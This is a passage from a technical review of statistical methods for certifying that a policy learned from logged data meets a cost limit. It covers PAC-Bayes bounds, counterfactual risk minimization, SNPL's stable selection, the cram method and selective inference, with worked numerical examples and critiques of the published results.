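Most of the improvement probably came from the estimator. The 2015 algorithm uses plain importance weights, while both newer methods predict each outcome with a regression model and weight only the prediction errors. In a rough calculation from the paper's formulas for the synthetic data, the contribution of each person whose treatment would change to the estimated gain has a standard deviation of about 37 with plain weights and 22 with the regression. Using the regression is therefore equivalent to having 2.8 times as much data. A fixed cutoff that passes 25% of the time with plain weights would pass about 49% of the time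 with the regression, nearly double. Less noise in the selection data and a better rule for choosing the cutoff could explain the rest.

This comparison favors the regression because the synthetic outcomes follow the linear model that the researchers fitted. The regression lacks this advantage on the French data, which is consistent with the smaller gain there.

The paper shows the additional pass rate from multiple testing only in plots. The advantage was largest on the second synthetic problem, where treatment has no average effect for most scores, helps people with the highest scores and harms those with the lowest. In such a problem, a small selection set is a poor guide to which cutoff will pass, so it makes sense to submit several. Cho and colleagues recommend CSPI as the simpler default and CSPI-MT for noisy problems of this kind.

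They checked the error rate on a third synthetic problem, in which treating nobody is best and every other cutoff is worse. Choosing the cutoff with the largest estimated gain, without a safety test, was wrong more than 80% of the time. CSPI and CSPI-MT kept the error rate at or below each level tested. The paper gives the sample size as 12,000 in the text but 2,000 in a caption. With 2,000 people, even treating everyone is less than half a standard error worse than treating nobody, so bad cutoffs are hard to distinguish from safe ones and the check is demanding. With 12,000, the gap is about 1.1 standard errors, and the check is easier to pass.

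### Why false discovery rate control promises less

Some methods for multiple testing control the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of errors among the candidates that pass. The best known, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, finds the largest j for which the jth-smallest p-value is at most jδ/K and passes the j candidates with the smallest p-values. It can pass many more candidates than Holm, but it doesn't give the guarantee needed to deploy one policy.

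Suppose there are 100 candidates. Ninety are so safe that they always pass, and the other ten are slightly over the limit but earn more reward. The estimates are independent and δ is 0.05. With the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, each of the ten bad candidates is tested at a level of at least 0.0455, so at least one of them passes in about 37% of runs. The expected share of bad candidates among those that pass is only 0.5%, because the 90 safe ones always pass too. But a user who deploys the passing candidate with the highest reward will deploy a bad one in about 37% of runs. With Holm, the ten bad candidates are initially tested at a level of 0.05/10 = 0.005, and the user deploys a bad one in about 5% of runs.

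The false discovery rate is a sensible target for someone who deploys every policy that passes, such as a company that certifies a separate policy for each of its many sites and can tolerate a few bad ones.

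## Certifying a choice from a continuous class of policies

Dividing δ among K candidates works when the list of candidates is fixed before anyone looks at the test data. Many searches have no such list. An optimizer like CMA-ES adjusts real-valued parameters, so it could end up at any of infinitely many policies. If it evaluates 2,000 policies, using δ/2,000 doesn't justify certifying the winner on the same logs, because those logs influenced which policies it evaluated.

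This correction is invalid because the logs determine which 2,000 policies the optimizer visits. The union bound adds up error probabilities for policies fixed in advance, but "the 700th policy the optimizer tried" can be a different policy on different logs. In the clinic example, which is the extreme case, a program can read off the treatments that failed and write down a policy that avoids them all, without comparing it with any other. The program has visited only one policy, so the correction would set K = 1 and leave δ unchanged, even though the policy's estimated cost is 0 and its true cost is 0.60. A valid correction has to cover every policy the search could have returned on any logs.

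The union bound can still do this for a large but finite class. Suppose a policy assigns one of ten treatments to each of 20 types of patient. There are 10²⁰ such policies, but Hoeffding's margin depends on that number only through its logarithm. With 5,000 visits and weights up to 10, the margin is 0.70 for the whole class and 0.17 for one fixed policy.

### Covering the class with a finite list

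For a class with real-valued parameters, the usual repair is a *cover*, a finite list that contains a close neighbor of every policy in the class:

1. Before seeing the logs, choose N policies so that every policy in the class has a neighbor on the list. Neighbors' weighted costs must differ by at most ε on every possible episode.
2. Bound the expected costs of all N listed policies at once, using error level δ/N for each.
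3. Let the search return any policy π in the class, and call its neighbor π′.
4. The expected cost of π is at most ε above that of π′, and the average weighted cost of π′ is at most ε above that of π.

If weighted costs lie between 0 and R, then with probability at least 1 − δ every policy in the class satisfies

expected cost ≤ average weighted cost + R · √(ln(N/δ) / 2n) + 2ε

A finer cover reduces ε but increases N. Suppose a policy has d parameters between 0 and 1, and changing one of them by h changes any weighted cost by at most h·R. A grid with m values per parameter then gives N = mᵈ and ε = d·R/(2m). With 5,000 episodes, δ = 0.05 and the best m, the total margins are:

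| Parameters | Margin as a multiple of R |
|---|---|
| One fixed policy | 0.017 |
| 1 | 0.032 |
| 10 | 0.094 |
| 100 | 0.31 |

If R is 10, the margin for 100 parameters is 3.1, which is useless for costs between 0 and 1.

The calculation also assumes that a small change in the parameters has a small effect. A policy that treats everyone above a cutoff violates this assumption, because moving the cutoff slightly can reverse the decision for some patient. More refined covers are based on the number of different sets of decisions the policies can produce on a given number of records. For 1,000 patients with different scores, all possible cutoffs produce only 1,001 different sets of decisions.

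### Counterfactual risk minimization

Swaminathan and Joachims (2015), in *Counterfactual Risk Minimization*, combined a cover of this refined kind with a margin that depends on each policy's variance. Their theorem is for single-decision problems with losses between −1 and 0, so a cost C between 0 and 1 enters as C − 1. For a policy π and logged episode i, define

uᵢ = (Cᵢ − 1) · min{M, π(aᵢ | sᵢ) / b(aᵢ | sᵢ)}

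where b is the behavior policy and M is a cap on the weight. Let ū be the average of the n values and V their sample variance. For n ≥ 16, with probability at least 1 − δ, every policy in the class satisfies

expected cost − 1 ≤ ū + √(18·V·Q / n) + 15·M·Q / (n − 1), where Q = ln(10·N/δ)

The covering number N is the smallest number of functions needed to approximate every policy's values of 1 + u/M on any 2n possible records, for the worst choice of records. For each policy, at least one of the functions must be within 1/n of the policy's values on all 2n records.

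Capping is safe here because it can only raise the estimated cost. The shift also removes the incentive to overfit propensities by avoiding logged actions, since a policy that avoids all of them gets ū = 0, the worst possible average.

The square-root term is the variance penalty. Suppose that, on 5,000 episodes, one policy has an average of −0.55 and a variance of 1, while another has an average of −0.58 and a variance of 25. Their standard errors are 0.014 and 0.071. The second policy has the lower average, but adding one standard error to each gives −0.536 and −0.509, so the first policy is chosen. The penalty makes the search less likely to choose policies whose estimates depend on a few heavily weighted episodes.

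The constants 18 and 15 make the theorem's margins too wide for a good certificate. With n = 5,000, M = 10, V = 1 and δ = 0.05, the two margin terms add up to 0.30 even if N is 1, compared with an empirical Bernstein margin of 0.056 for one policy under similar conditions. If N is a million, the total is 0.84, and reducing it to 0.05 would take about 240,000 episodes.

N itself is a further obstacle. Sakhi, Alquier and Chopin (2022), in *PAC-Bayesian Offline Contextual Bandits With Guarantees*, point out that users can't compute this complexity term even for simple policy classes. Swaminathan and Joachims therefore use the theorem as a guide for training. Their algorithm, POEM, minimizes

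ū + λ · √(V/n)

and chooses λ using a quarter of the data as a validation set. By the theorem, the factor in front of √(V/n) would have to be at least 9.8 at δ = 0.05, with the M term added on top. A λ that merely does well in validation offers no such guarantee, so the minimized value is not an upper bound on cost.

As a training method, POEM worked. The researchers compared it with the same search without a variance penalty on four multi-label data sets. These are the average numbers of wrong labels per test item over ten runs:

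| Data set | Behavior policy | No variance penalty | POEM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scene | 1.543 | 1.193 | 1.168 |
| Yeast | 5.547 | 4.635 | 4.480 |
| TMC | 3.445 | 2.808 | 2.197 |
| LYRL | 1.463 | 0.921 | 0.918 |

The improvement was statistically significant on all four datasets, though it was tiny on LYRL. POEM can still supply the candidate policy for an ordinary safety test.

### PAC-Bayes

A covering bound gets looser as the policy class gets larger, even if the search stays in a small part of the class. A PAC-Bayes ("probably approximately correct" Bayes) bound gets looser as the search moves further from a starting point. Before seeing the data, the user fixes a probability distribution P over policies, the *prior*. After seeing the data, the user may choose any other distribution Q, the *posterior*, which doesn't have to come from Bayes' rule. Flynn, Reeb and colleagues (2022) explain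 in *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Bandit Problems* that the bounds apply to any algorithm that returns a distribution over policies.

The charge is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of ln(Q/P) over policies drawn from Q:

KL(Q‖P) = E over Q of ln(Q(π) / P(π))

With a uniform prior over 1,000 policies, a posterior that puts all its probability on one policy has a divergence from the prior of ln 1,000 ≈ 6.9, and the resulting penalty is similar to the union bound's. A posterior spread evenly over the best 100 policies has a divergence of only ln 10 ≈ 2.3. In a continuous class with a smooth prior, a posterior concentrated on a single policy has infinite divergence, so the posterior has to be spread out. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, suggests that PAC-Bayes is most useful when the class is large but the good policies cluster together.

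A standard bound, due to McAllester, covers costs between 0 and 1. With probability at least 1 − δ, for every posterior Q at once,

expected cost under Q ≤ average observed cost under Q + √((KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / 2n)

For 5,000 episodes, δ = 0.05 and a divergence of 10, the logarithm is 7.95, and the margin is √(17.95/10,000) = 0.042. Hoeffding's margin for one fixed policy is 0.017. These are margins for costs without importance weights. If weighted costs can be as large as R, both margins grow by a factor of R:

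| Divergence | Margin, R = 1 | Margin, R = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed policy, Hoeffding | 0.017 | 0.17 |
| 0 | 0.028 | 0.28 |
| 10 | 0.042 | 0.42 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 1.04 |
| 1,000 | 0.32 | 3.17 |

The proof shows why the logs may influence Q but not P. For each policy, choose a number f that measures how much the logs understate its cost, scaled so that eᶠ averages at most 1 over all possible logs. (McAllester's bound has 2√n in place of 1.) Then:

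1. Average eᶠ over the policies in the prior. Because P does not depend on the logs, this average also has an expected value of at most 1.
2. By Markov's inequality, the average exceeds 1/δ with probability at most δ.
3. For any Q, the average of f under Q is at most KL(Q‖P) plus the logarithm of the average of eᶠ under P. This inequality always holds, whatever the logs contain.
4. So with probability at least 1 − δ, the average of f is at most KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ) for every Q.

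The only probabilistic step in the proof is Markov's inequality, which involves the prior P but not the posterior Q, so the user can try any number of posteriors on the same logs. If the user adjusted P after seeing those logs, the first step of the proof would fail.

### A certificate for a random policy

The certificate limits the average cost of policies drawn from Q, so individual policies may exceed the limit. Suppose Q puts 80% of its probability on policies with a cost of 0.40 and 20% on policies with a cost of 0.70. The average is 0.46, so Q meets a limit of 0.50. But someone who draws one policy and keeps it has a 20% chance of getting one with a cost of 0.70. To get the certified average, the user must draw a new policy for every episode. The certificate also doesn't cover the policy at the center of Q, which a user might prefer to deploy because it isn't random.

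In a single-decision problem, drawing a new policy from Q each time is equivalent to following one stochastic policy, which takes each action with the probability that Q assigns to policies that would take it. The bound then applies directly to that stochastic policy if the estimator is linear in the action probabilities, meaning that the estimate for a mixture of policies is the same mixture of their estimates. Capping the ratio π/b makes the estimator nonlinear, so Sakhi and colleagues instead raise small values of b to a minimum τ. *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026) lists several other ways to control the weights while keeping the estimator linear.

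When an episode has several decisions, the user has to draw one policy at the start and follow it to the end. Drawing again at each step creates a different policy, which may perform differently.

### Results for contextual bandits

Most of the evidence comes from *contextual bandits*, problems in which a system observes a situation, takes one action and observes its cost. Sakhi and colleagues turned four classification data sets into such problems. The action is a label, and the cost is −1 if the label is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The logs ranged from 29,444 records with 101 possible labels to 153,700 records with 81 possible labels.

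The researchers trained each behavior policy on a separate 5% of the training data and varied its randomness to create different settings. They centered a Gaussian prior on that policy's parameters. With δ = 0.05, they minimized each bound directly over Gaussian posteriors and checked whether the resulting value was below the behavior policy's own cost, which would certify an improvement.

Sakhi and colleagues tested an older bound, adapted from *Bayesian Counterfactual Risk Minimization* (2018), and it never certified an improvement. Its margin grows in proportion to 1/τ, the largest possible weight for a deterministic policy, which was 101 on one of the data sets. They also tested a bound based on work by Catoni, which they prove is never looser than the older one. It certified an improvement in most settings, but sometimes failed to on two data sets when the behavior policy was close to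 deterministic.

The third bound certified an improvement in every setting. It subtracts a constant of −1/2 from each cost before weighting, which lowers the variance. Its main term grows with the square root of the weights' average size instead of their maximum. This bound was weakest when the behavior policy was nearly uniform, where Catoni's bound sometimes gave a better guarantee.

The comparison treats the behavior policy's cost as known. With 57,000 records, a Hoeffding margin for the estimated cost is only about 0.005, so the estimation error matters only when the certified improvement is small.

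Sakhi, Aouali and colleagues (2024), in *Logarithmic Smoothing for Pessimistic Off-Policy Evaluation, Selection and Learning*, obtained a tighter bound by compressing large weights instead of cutting them off. For costs between 0 and 1, a slightly simplified version is

expected cost − 1 ≤ −(1/n) Σ (π(aᵢ | sᵢ)/λ) · ln(1 + λ(1 − Cᵢ)/b(aᵢ | sᵢ)) + (KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ)) / (λn)

Here π is the mixture policy defined by Q, and λ is a positive number fixed in advance. The largest weight does not appear in the margin. With λ = 0.04, a zero-cost episode with a weight of 10 counts as 8.4, and one with a weight of 1,000 counts as 93.

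Suppose treatments in the clinic work often enough that a posterior with divergence 10 has a true cost of 0.45. With 5,000 visits and ten equally likely treatments, McAllester's bound would typically be about 0.87. Logarithmic smoothing with λ = 0.04 gives about 0.60, slightly lower than the 0.62 that Hoeffding's inequality gives for a single fixed policy. But searching over policies still loosens the bound, because logarithmic smoothing with a suitable λ would give about 0.53 for a fixed policy.

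The researchers tested the method in 200 scenarios, combining four data sets, five behavior policies and ten random seeds. Averaged over the scenarios, the bound guaranteed 26.31% of the possible improvement from the behavior policy to a perfect one, and the learned policies achieved 36.76%. The guarantee was better than those from four earlier PAC-Bayes bounds, including the one from *Exponential Smoothing for Off-Policy Learning* (2023). The learned policies were about as good as those from the best competitor, implicit exploration. The averages don't show in how many scenarios the bound certified an improvement.

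These are favorable conditions for PAC-Bayes: tens of thousands of independent records, one decision per record, and exactly known behavior probabilities. Flynn and colleagues also trained randomized neural network policies with useful guarantees, so the method isn't limited to the linear scores that Sakhi and colleagues used.

Newer work relaxes some of the conditions. Haddouche and Sakhi (2025), in *Sequential Off-Policy Learning with Logarithmic Smoothing*, extend the bound to systems that repeatedly retrain and redeploy their policy. A single δ covers all rounds, even though each round's behavior policy depends on earlier data. The prior, however, must not depend on any of the data. *PAC-Bayesian Reward-Certified Outcome Weighted Learning* (2026) allows for rewards measured with error. It subtracts a known limit on the error from each reward and bounds the policy's value from below, without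 splitting the data.

### Learning the prior from the selection data

A prior may depend on data, provided the bound is computed on other data. *Deep Actor-Critics with Tight Risk Certificates* (2025) defines a prior as a distribution that is independent of the validation data and a posterior as one that depends on them. A user can therefore learn P from the selection data, then choose Q and compute the bound on the test data. Unlike in the ordinary safety test, the search can continue on the test data because the bound accounts for it through the divergence between Q and P.

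For two Gaussian distributions with the same spread σ, the divergence is the squared distance between their centers divided by 2σ². If learning the prior on 1,000 of the 5,000 episodes halves that distance, the divergence falls from 10 to 2.5. McAllester's margin on the remaining 4,000 episodes is then 0.036·R, compared with 0.042·R for the original prior and all 5,000 episodes. In this example, splitting narrows the margin if it brings the divergence below about 6.5.

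For a single candidate evaluated on 4,000 episodes, the ordinary safety test has a Hoeffding margin of 0.019·R. The PAC-Bayes test would pass more easily only if its posterior's average weighted cost were at least 0.017·R below the candidate's. If the selection data already point to a good policy, the ordinary test is probably the better choice.

Flynn and colleagues found that some PAC-Bayes bounds were surprisingly tight, particularly with priors that depended on data. A behavior policy fixed before logging began is a convenient prior because it uses up no test episodes. For this reason, Sakhi and colleagues obtained the behavior policy in their experiments from separate data. An operator who retuned the behavior policy during logging can't center the prior on the final version without invalidating the proof.

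### Episodes with several decisions

*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* notes that the basic PAC-Bayes inequality assumes independent data and bounded losses, and that typical reinforcement learning problems violate both. If whole episodes are independent, treating each one as a single record handles the dependence between steps, but the weights can still be very large. With two equally likely actions and 20 steps, a weight can reach 2²⁰, or about a million, which increases the margin from 0.042 to about 44,000.

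Logarithmic smoothing can't recover information that the logs don't contain. In this example, there is only about a 0.5% chance that any of the 5,000 episodes follows a given deterministic policy from start to finish. Sakhi and colleagues leave extending their bounds to general offline reinforcement learning for future work.

Other PAC-Bayes results for multi-step problems answer somewhat different questions. In *PAC-Bayesian Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, Milani Fard, Pineau and Szepesvári (2012) gave the first PAC-Bayes bound for batch reinforcement learning with approximate value functions. They used it to select models when transferring knowledge between tasks, and found that good priors helped and misleading ones were ignored.

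*PAC-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Trains Generalizable Policies* (Zitouni, Hennequin and colleagues, 2025) allows for dependence between steps through the mixing time, which measures how quickly a process forgets its starting state. The paper reports informative certificates for Soft Actor-Critic, a widely used learning algorithm, on several continuous control tasks. Its own algorithm uses the bound to guide exploration during training, collecting new data where it needs them, which isn't possible with a fixed set of logs.

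## Choosing and certifying on the full data with stable selection

Splitting the data keeps the test independent of the search but gives each only part of the logs. Stable selection uses all the logs for both and limits how much any single episode can affect the choice of policy. If replacing one episode barely changes which policy is chosen, the choice depends little on random errors in the logs. The search can then exploit those errors only slightly, and a small reduction in δ corrects for this.

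Drawing a policy at random without looking at the logs is perfectly stable and needs no correction. The search in the clinic example is at the other extreme. It uses the logs to find which treatment failed for each patient, so replacing a single visit can change the policy it returns.

### ε-stability and maximum information

Let A be a search that uses random numbers, and let D and D′ be two sets of logs that differ in one episode. The search is *ε-stable* if, for every such pair and every set E of possible outputs,

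Pr(A(D) ∈ E) ≤ e^ε · Pr(A(D′) ∈ E)

The probabilities here come only from the search's random numbers. With ε = 0.001, replacing one episode changes the probability of any output by a factor of at most 1.001. The definition comes from differential privacy, the study of how to publish statistics without revealing any one person's record.

An ordinary search isn't ε-stable for any ε. If it always returns policy 1 on D and policy 2 on D′, the inequality requires 1 ≤ e^ε · 0, which is false. A stable search therefore has to randomize unless it ignores the logs.

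*Maximum information* measures how much the choice depends on the whole data set. It compares testing the chosen policies on the logs D that produced them with testing them on D″, an independent set of the same size. For any event E that involves both the chosen policies and the test logs, it asks how much likelier E is in the first case:

I = max over E of ln[(Pr((A(D), D) ∈ E) − δ′) / Pr((A(D), D″) ∈ E)]

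The small number δ′ is an allowance for rare events. For an ε-stable search on n independent episodes, *SNPL* cites a bound from the privacy literature:

I ≤ nε²/2 + ε · √(n · ln(2/δ′) / 2)

The corrected error level follows in four steps:

1. Let E be the event that some chosen policy's upper cost bound lies below its expected cost.
2. On independent logs, bounds computed at a level δ_c make E happen with probability at most δ_c, because the search didn't see those logs.
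3. On the logs that the search did see, the definition of I limits the probability of E to e^I · δ_c + δ′.
4. Setting this equal to δ and solving for δ_c gives

δ_c = (δ − δ′) · exp(−nε²/2 − ε · √(n · ln(2/δ′) / 2))

The user picks the δ′ that maximizes δ_c, which doesn't require looking at the logs. With 5,000 episodes, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.00141, the best δ′ is about 0.0006. The two terms in the exponent are 0.005 and 0.201, so δ_c = 0.0494 · e^(−0.206) = 0.040.

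The correction depends on n and ε only through ε√n, which the paper calls γ. In the running example, with a cost limit of 0.50 and a standard deviation of 1, it works out as follows:

| γ = ε√n | Corrected level | Highest average that passes | Candidates for which a union bound is equally strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.040 | 0.475 | 1.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.017 | 0.470 | 3 |
| 1 | 0.0049 | 0.463 | 10 |
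| 2 | 0.0002 | 0.450 | 240 |

The formula does not depend on the number of policies in the class. With γ = 0.1, certifying one policy chosen from 3,000 is barely stricter than certifying a policy fixed in advance. The paper recommends a γ of at most 0.5 and claims, based on a plot, that the corrected level then stays at roughly half of δ or more, but its formula gives a level closer to a third of δ at γ = 0.5.

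Stable selection improves the certificate only slightly if the averages are roughly normal, because a 20/80 split already passes policies with an average of up to 0.474. Its main advantage would be choosing the policy using 5,000 episodes instead of 1,000, but the noise that makes the search stable also makes the choice worse.

### How SNPL chooses and certifies

SNPL (safe noisy policy learning) is for problems with one decision per episode, a finite list of policies and known behavior probabilities. Call a policy's *slack* the cost limit minus its upper cost bound, so that a policy passes if its slack is positive. If there are several limits, use the smallest slack. The algorithm then has five steps:

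1. Calculate B, the most that replacing one episode can change any policy's slack.
2. Draw a random threshold from a Laplace distribution, which is symmetric and peaks at zero, with scale 2Bη/ε. (The scale is the average distance from zero.)
3. Go through the policies in order. Compute each one's slack from all the logs, add fresh Laplace noise with scale 4Bη/ε, and keep the policy if the result exceeds the threshold. Stop after keeping η policies.
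4. Discard the noise, and compute bounds on all the logs that hold jointly, at the corrected level, for every policy kept.
5. Return the policy with the highest estimated reward among those that pass. If none passes, keep the existing policy.

The noise in the third step makes the selection stable, since without it one episode could push a policy across the threshold. Its scale depends on η, the number of policies kept, and not on the number scanned. The last step can use the logs freely because the bounds cover all the remaining policies.

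One version of SNPL uses an empirical Bernstein bound with a union bound over the η policies and is valid at any sample size. The other uses a regression estimator with a sup-t band and relies on large samples. The algorithm as printed uses the uncorrected error level in its final check, but the proof and the text both require the corrected level, which implementations should use.

### Results on text messages

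The researchers tested SNPL on data from a large consumer technology company that was deciding which users should get SMS messages. A policy had to improve user retention without raising delivery costs by more than 50%. The company had randomly assigned each user to one of two treatments with equal probability, so no importance weight exceeds 2.

The data set had about 1.2 million observations, but the researchers used most of them to build the class of 2,949 policies. That left about 13,000, roughly 1%, for choosing and certifying, so the experiment itself began with a large data split. The researchers drew samples of various sizes with replacement from these 13,000 and ran 300 simulations with δ = 0.1. They compared SNPL with data splitting that used 25%, 50% or 75% of each sample for selection, and with the Bonferroni correction, a union bound over the whole class.

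With the finite-sample bounds and 12,000 observations, SNPL returned a new policy in 99.3% of runs, while no other method did so in more than 34%. SNPL's average gain in retention was 150% higher than the best alternative's. With 8,000 observations, its pass rate was more than 0.6 higher. The large-sample version had a smaller advantage, about 0.3 at 1,000 observations. By 4,000 observations, Bonferroni had a larger average gain than SNPL.

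The paper attributes the result to unstable choices and wide bounds. Most of the effects were small compared with the noise, so a policy that looked safe in the selection data often failed in the test data, while correcting for all 2,949 policies widened the bounds, so safe policies passed less often. The widths from the paper's Bernstein formula support the second half of this. For 12,000 observations with a standard deviation of 1, they are:

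| Method | Policies tested | Observations in the test | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split, 25% for selection | 1 | 9,000 | 0.032 |
| SNPL | 10 | 12,000 | 0.037 |
| Split, 50% for selection | 1 | 6,000 | 0.040 |
| Bonferroni | 2,949 | 12,000 | 0.055 |
| Split, 75% for selection | 1 | 3,000 | 0.061 |

SNPL did much better than the 25% split despite having a wider margin, so using all the data for the bounds can't explain the difference. The reason may be that SNPL tested ten candidates instead of one.

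How it picked those ten is less clear. *SNPL* gives the settings as γ = 0.1 and η = 10. With 12,000 observations, its formulas then give B ≈ 0.003 and ε ≈ 0.0009, so the noise added to each slack has a scale of about 125. The outcomes lie between 0 and 1, so the true slack before any margin is between −1 and 1. Moving a policy's slack from the worst end of that range to the best would raise the policy's chance of being kept by less than one percentage point.

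If the program used the settings as printed, it chose its ten policies almost at random, typically from the first 20 or so on the list. More data would help only slowly, because the noise shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. Reducing the noise scale to 0.05 would take about 75 billion observations.

This doesn't affect the guarantee, since no choice is more stable than a random one, but it suggests a different explanation for the high pass rate. The class came from a much larger data set and roughly traced the best available trade-offs between cost and retention, so it may have contained many policies that could pass. Ten policies taken from it nearly at random would then usually include one that did. A user could get the same benefit by drawing ten policies before looking at the logs and applying an ordinary union bound, with no stability correction. The experiments don't include that comparison.

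### Results on cleaner synthetic data

The same paper reports a simulation with effects that are larger relative to the noise, and there the ranking reverses. Each run had 1,000 observations, and all methods used the large-sample bounds:

| Method | Pass rate, 2,500 policies | Average gain, 2,500 policies | Pass rate, 500 policies | Average gain, 500 policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split, 25% for selection | 0.513 | 0.051 | 0.466 | 0.046 |
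| Split, 50% for selection | 0.396 | 0.040 | 0.400 | 0.038 |
| Split, 75% for selection | 0.206 | 0.018 | 0.206 | 0.017 |
| Bonferroni | 0.543 | 0.036 | 0.626 | 0.050 |
| SNPL | 0.200 | 0.024 | 0.186 | 0.021 |

The researchers say they designed SNPL for large classes and weak signals, and that they plan to look for better settings. When the signal is strong, good policies can already be found from the selection data, and some policies clear their limits by enough to pass even after a correction for the whole class.

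The simulation is simple enough to check this. Each person has three characteristics, X₁, X₂ and X₃, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Treatment lowers the probability of outcome 1 by X₂/2 and raises the probability of outcome 2 by X₁X₃/2. A new policy must beat the existing one on outcome 1 and keep at least 90% of its value on outcome 2. By a rough calculation, treating only people with X₂ below about 0.42 meets both requirements with a margin of about 3.5 standard errors. A method that uses the data to search for a policy has a good chance of finding one like this.

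With noise as large as the formulas give, SNPL can't search for a suitable policy. If the list of policies follows the order in which the paper describes the class, the first ones treat almost nobody. Those policies have nearly the largest possible gain on outcome 1, which is 0.125, but they clear the limit on outcome 2 by only about one standard error, so they seldom pass. The reported figures fit this account. Dividing the average gain by the pass rate gives 0.12 per returned policy for SNPL and 0.066 for Bonferroni. However, a method that was good at choosing high-gain policies could produce the same ratio, so the figures don't prove the account.

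The results of the three splits differ for a simpler reason. These splits use the margin for the selection data, whereas the 2015 algorithm predicts the test's margin from the size of the test data. The selection margin is too wide when the selection set is small and too narrow when it is large. With 25% of the data for selection, using it is like multiplying the predicted margin by about 1.7, and with 75%, by about 0.6. The earlier formula then gives a borderline candidate a chance of passing of roughly 70% with the 25% split, 50% with the even split and a third with the 75% split, the same order as in the table. The 75% split might have done better if it had predicted the margin from the size of the test data.

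*SNPL* defines safety by the share of all runs that return a policy over a limit, but the error rates in both experiments cover only runs that returned a new policy. SNPL and Bonferroni made no errors, while the 75% split reached an error rate of 0.44 in the large-sample SMS experiment with 500 observations or fewer. If that split returned a new policy in 10% of runs, 0.44 would mean errors in 4.4% of all runs, which is within the 10% allowed. The paper attributes this rate to the small sample, which may be right, but the rate alone doesn't show that the guarantee failed.

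### Why cross-fitting does not certify the final policy

Cross-fitting seems to let an analyst use every episode for both choosing and testing policies without adding noise. As in cross-validation, each of, say, five folds serves in turn as the test data for a policy chosen on the other four, so no policy is tested on an episode that helped to choose it.

But the average of the five results comes from five different policies, and the user usually wants to deploy a sixth, trained on all the logs. In a conference talk on the cram method, Imai (2024) points out that cross-validation evaluates a learning algorithm's average performance, not the rule it finally learned, and therefore understates the uncertainty.

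Suppose a search returns a policy with a cost of 0.44 on 80% of data sets and one with a cost of 0.60 on the other 20%. The average cost is 0.472, which is below the 0.477 needed to pass with 5,000 episodes and a limit of 0.50. But one in five of the returned policies breaks the limit, and an estimate of the average doesn't show whether the policy returned on a particular data set is one of them.

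A user can instead certify one of the five fold policies. Each policy is independent of its own test fold, so testing each at δ/5 is valid. The margin is then computed from only 1,000 episodes at a level of 0.01, and the highest passing average falls to 0.426, below the 0.474 that a 20/80 split allows.

The large-sample version of SNPL uses cross-fitting for the regression model that predicts outcomes. It fits the model on the other folds, so that no observation influences its own prediction. This protects the estimate for a given policy, but it does not correct for how the user chose the policy.

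### The cram method

Jia, Imai and Li (2024), in *The Cram Method for Efficient Simultaneous Learning and Evaluation*, evaluate the final policy by following how it changes as the data accumulate. The method divides the data into T batches and starts from the existing policy, π₀:

1. Learn π₁ from batch 1, and estimate how much better it is than π₀ on batches 2 to T.
2. Learn π₂ from batches 1 and 2, and estimate how much better it is than π₁ on batches 3 to T.
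3. Continue until only one batch is left for evaluation.
4. Add up the estimated improvements, and learn the final policy, π_T, from all the batches.

The sum works because the intermediate policies cancel. If V is a policy's value, then

V(π_T) − V(π₀) = [V(π₁) − V(π₀)] + [V(π₂) − V(π₁)] + ... + [V(π_T) − V(π_T₋₁)]

The method estimates each difference between two policies on data that was not used to produce either one. No such data remains for the last difference, so the method leaves it out and assumes it is small.

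This requires a different kind of stability from SNPL's. The average change in the policy from one batch to the next must shrink faster than 1/t, where t is the number of batches used so far. Later changes are evaluated on fewer episodes, so they must be small to keep the errors from accumulating. If a learning algorithm's changes don't shrink fast enough by themselves, Imai suggests mixing each new policy with the previous one and giving the new one less and less weight. He recommends choosing the weights so that the mixing doesn't alter the algorithm for at least the first 80% of the data.

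The omitted term can matter in a certificate. Suppose costs lie between 0 and 1, each episode has one decision, and the last batch changes the treatment of 2% of patients. The final policy's cost could then be up to 0.02 higher than the sum implies, which is most of the 0.023 margin in the running example.

Imai applied the method to a clinical trial of estrogen for late-stage prostate cancer, where the policy decides which patients to treat and the outcome is length of survival. He used batches of 5% and compared the result with a split that put 80% of the data in training:

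| | Cram | 80/20 split |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated gain over treating nobody | 7.77 | 3.90 |
| Standard error | 4.42 | 6.65 |
| 90% confidence interval | 0.50 to 15.04 | −7.03 to 14.84 |

The lower end of a 90% interval is a 95% lower bound, so the cram policy would pass a test for improvement at δ = 0.05 and the policy from the data split would not. Cram's estimate is higher, but the difference is well within the noise, and the split left only a fifth of the data for evaluation. With four fifths for evaluation, as in the 2015 algorithm, the standard error would have been roughly 3.3, lower than cram's, though the policy would have been learned from much less data. The comparison is most relevant to someone who needs most of the data for learning.

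*SNPL* objects that cram handles one outcome at a time, gives confidence intervals without a safety guarantee, and needs repeated retraining. The objection about guarantees seems too strong. If cram's one-sided bound is valid for the final policy, returning the policy only when the bound meets the limit certifies it, by the same argument as for a split. With several limits, one can require the policy to pass each test at the full δ. Retraining takes a lot of computation for some algorithms, but not for those that can update a policy one batch at a time.

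A more serious limitation is that cram's guarantee holds only as the number of batches grows, and Imai's recommended batch size gives 20 batches. The guarantee also requires the search to settle on a policy other than the existing one. The *cramR* software package makes the method easy to try by reporting estimates, standard errors and confidence intervals, but it doesn't check whether a policy has stabilized enough for the theory to apply.

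 For that, Imai suggests plotting the estimated differences between successive policies.

### Selective inference

Selective inference leaves the search unchanged and adjusts the bound. It computes the bound from the distribution of the selected policy's estimate, conditional on that policy having been selected.

Suppose several candidates have independent, roughly normal estimates with a standard error of 0.0141, and the search picks the lowest, which is 0.465. Given the other estimates, the winner could only have won with an estimate below the runner-up's. Its estimate therefore follows a normal distribution cut off at the runner-up's value. The upper bound is the expected cost at which an estimate of 0.465 or lower would have a probability of exactly 5% under the cut-off distribution:

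| Runner-up's estimate | Upper bound for the winner |
|---|---|
| 0.466 | over 1 |
| 0.480 | 0.508 |
| 0.500 | 0.490 |
| No other candidate | 0.488 |

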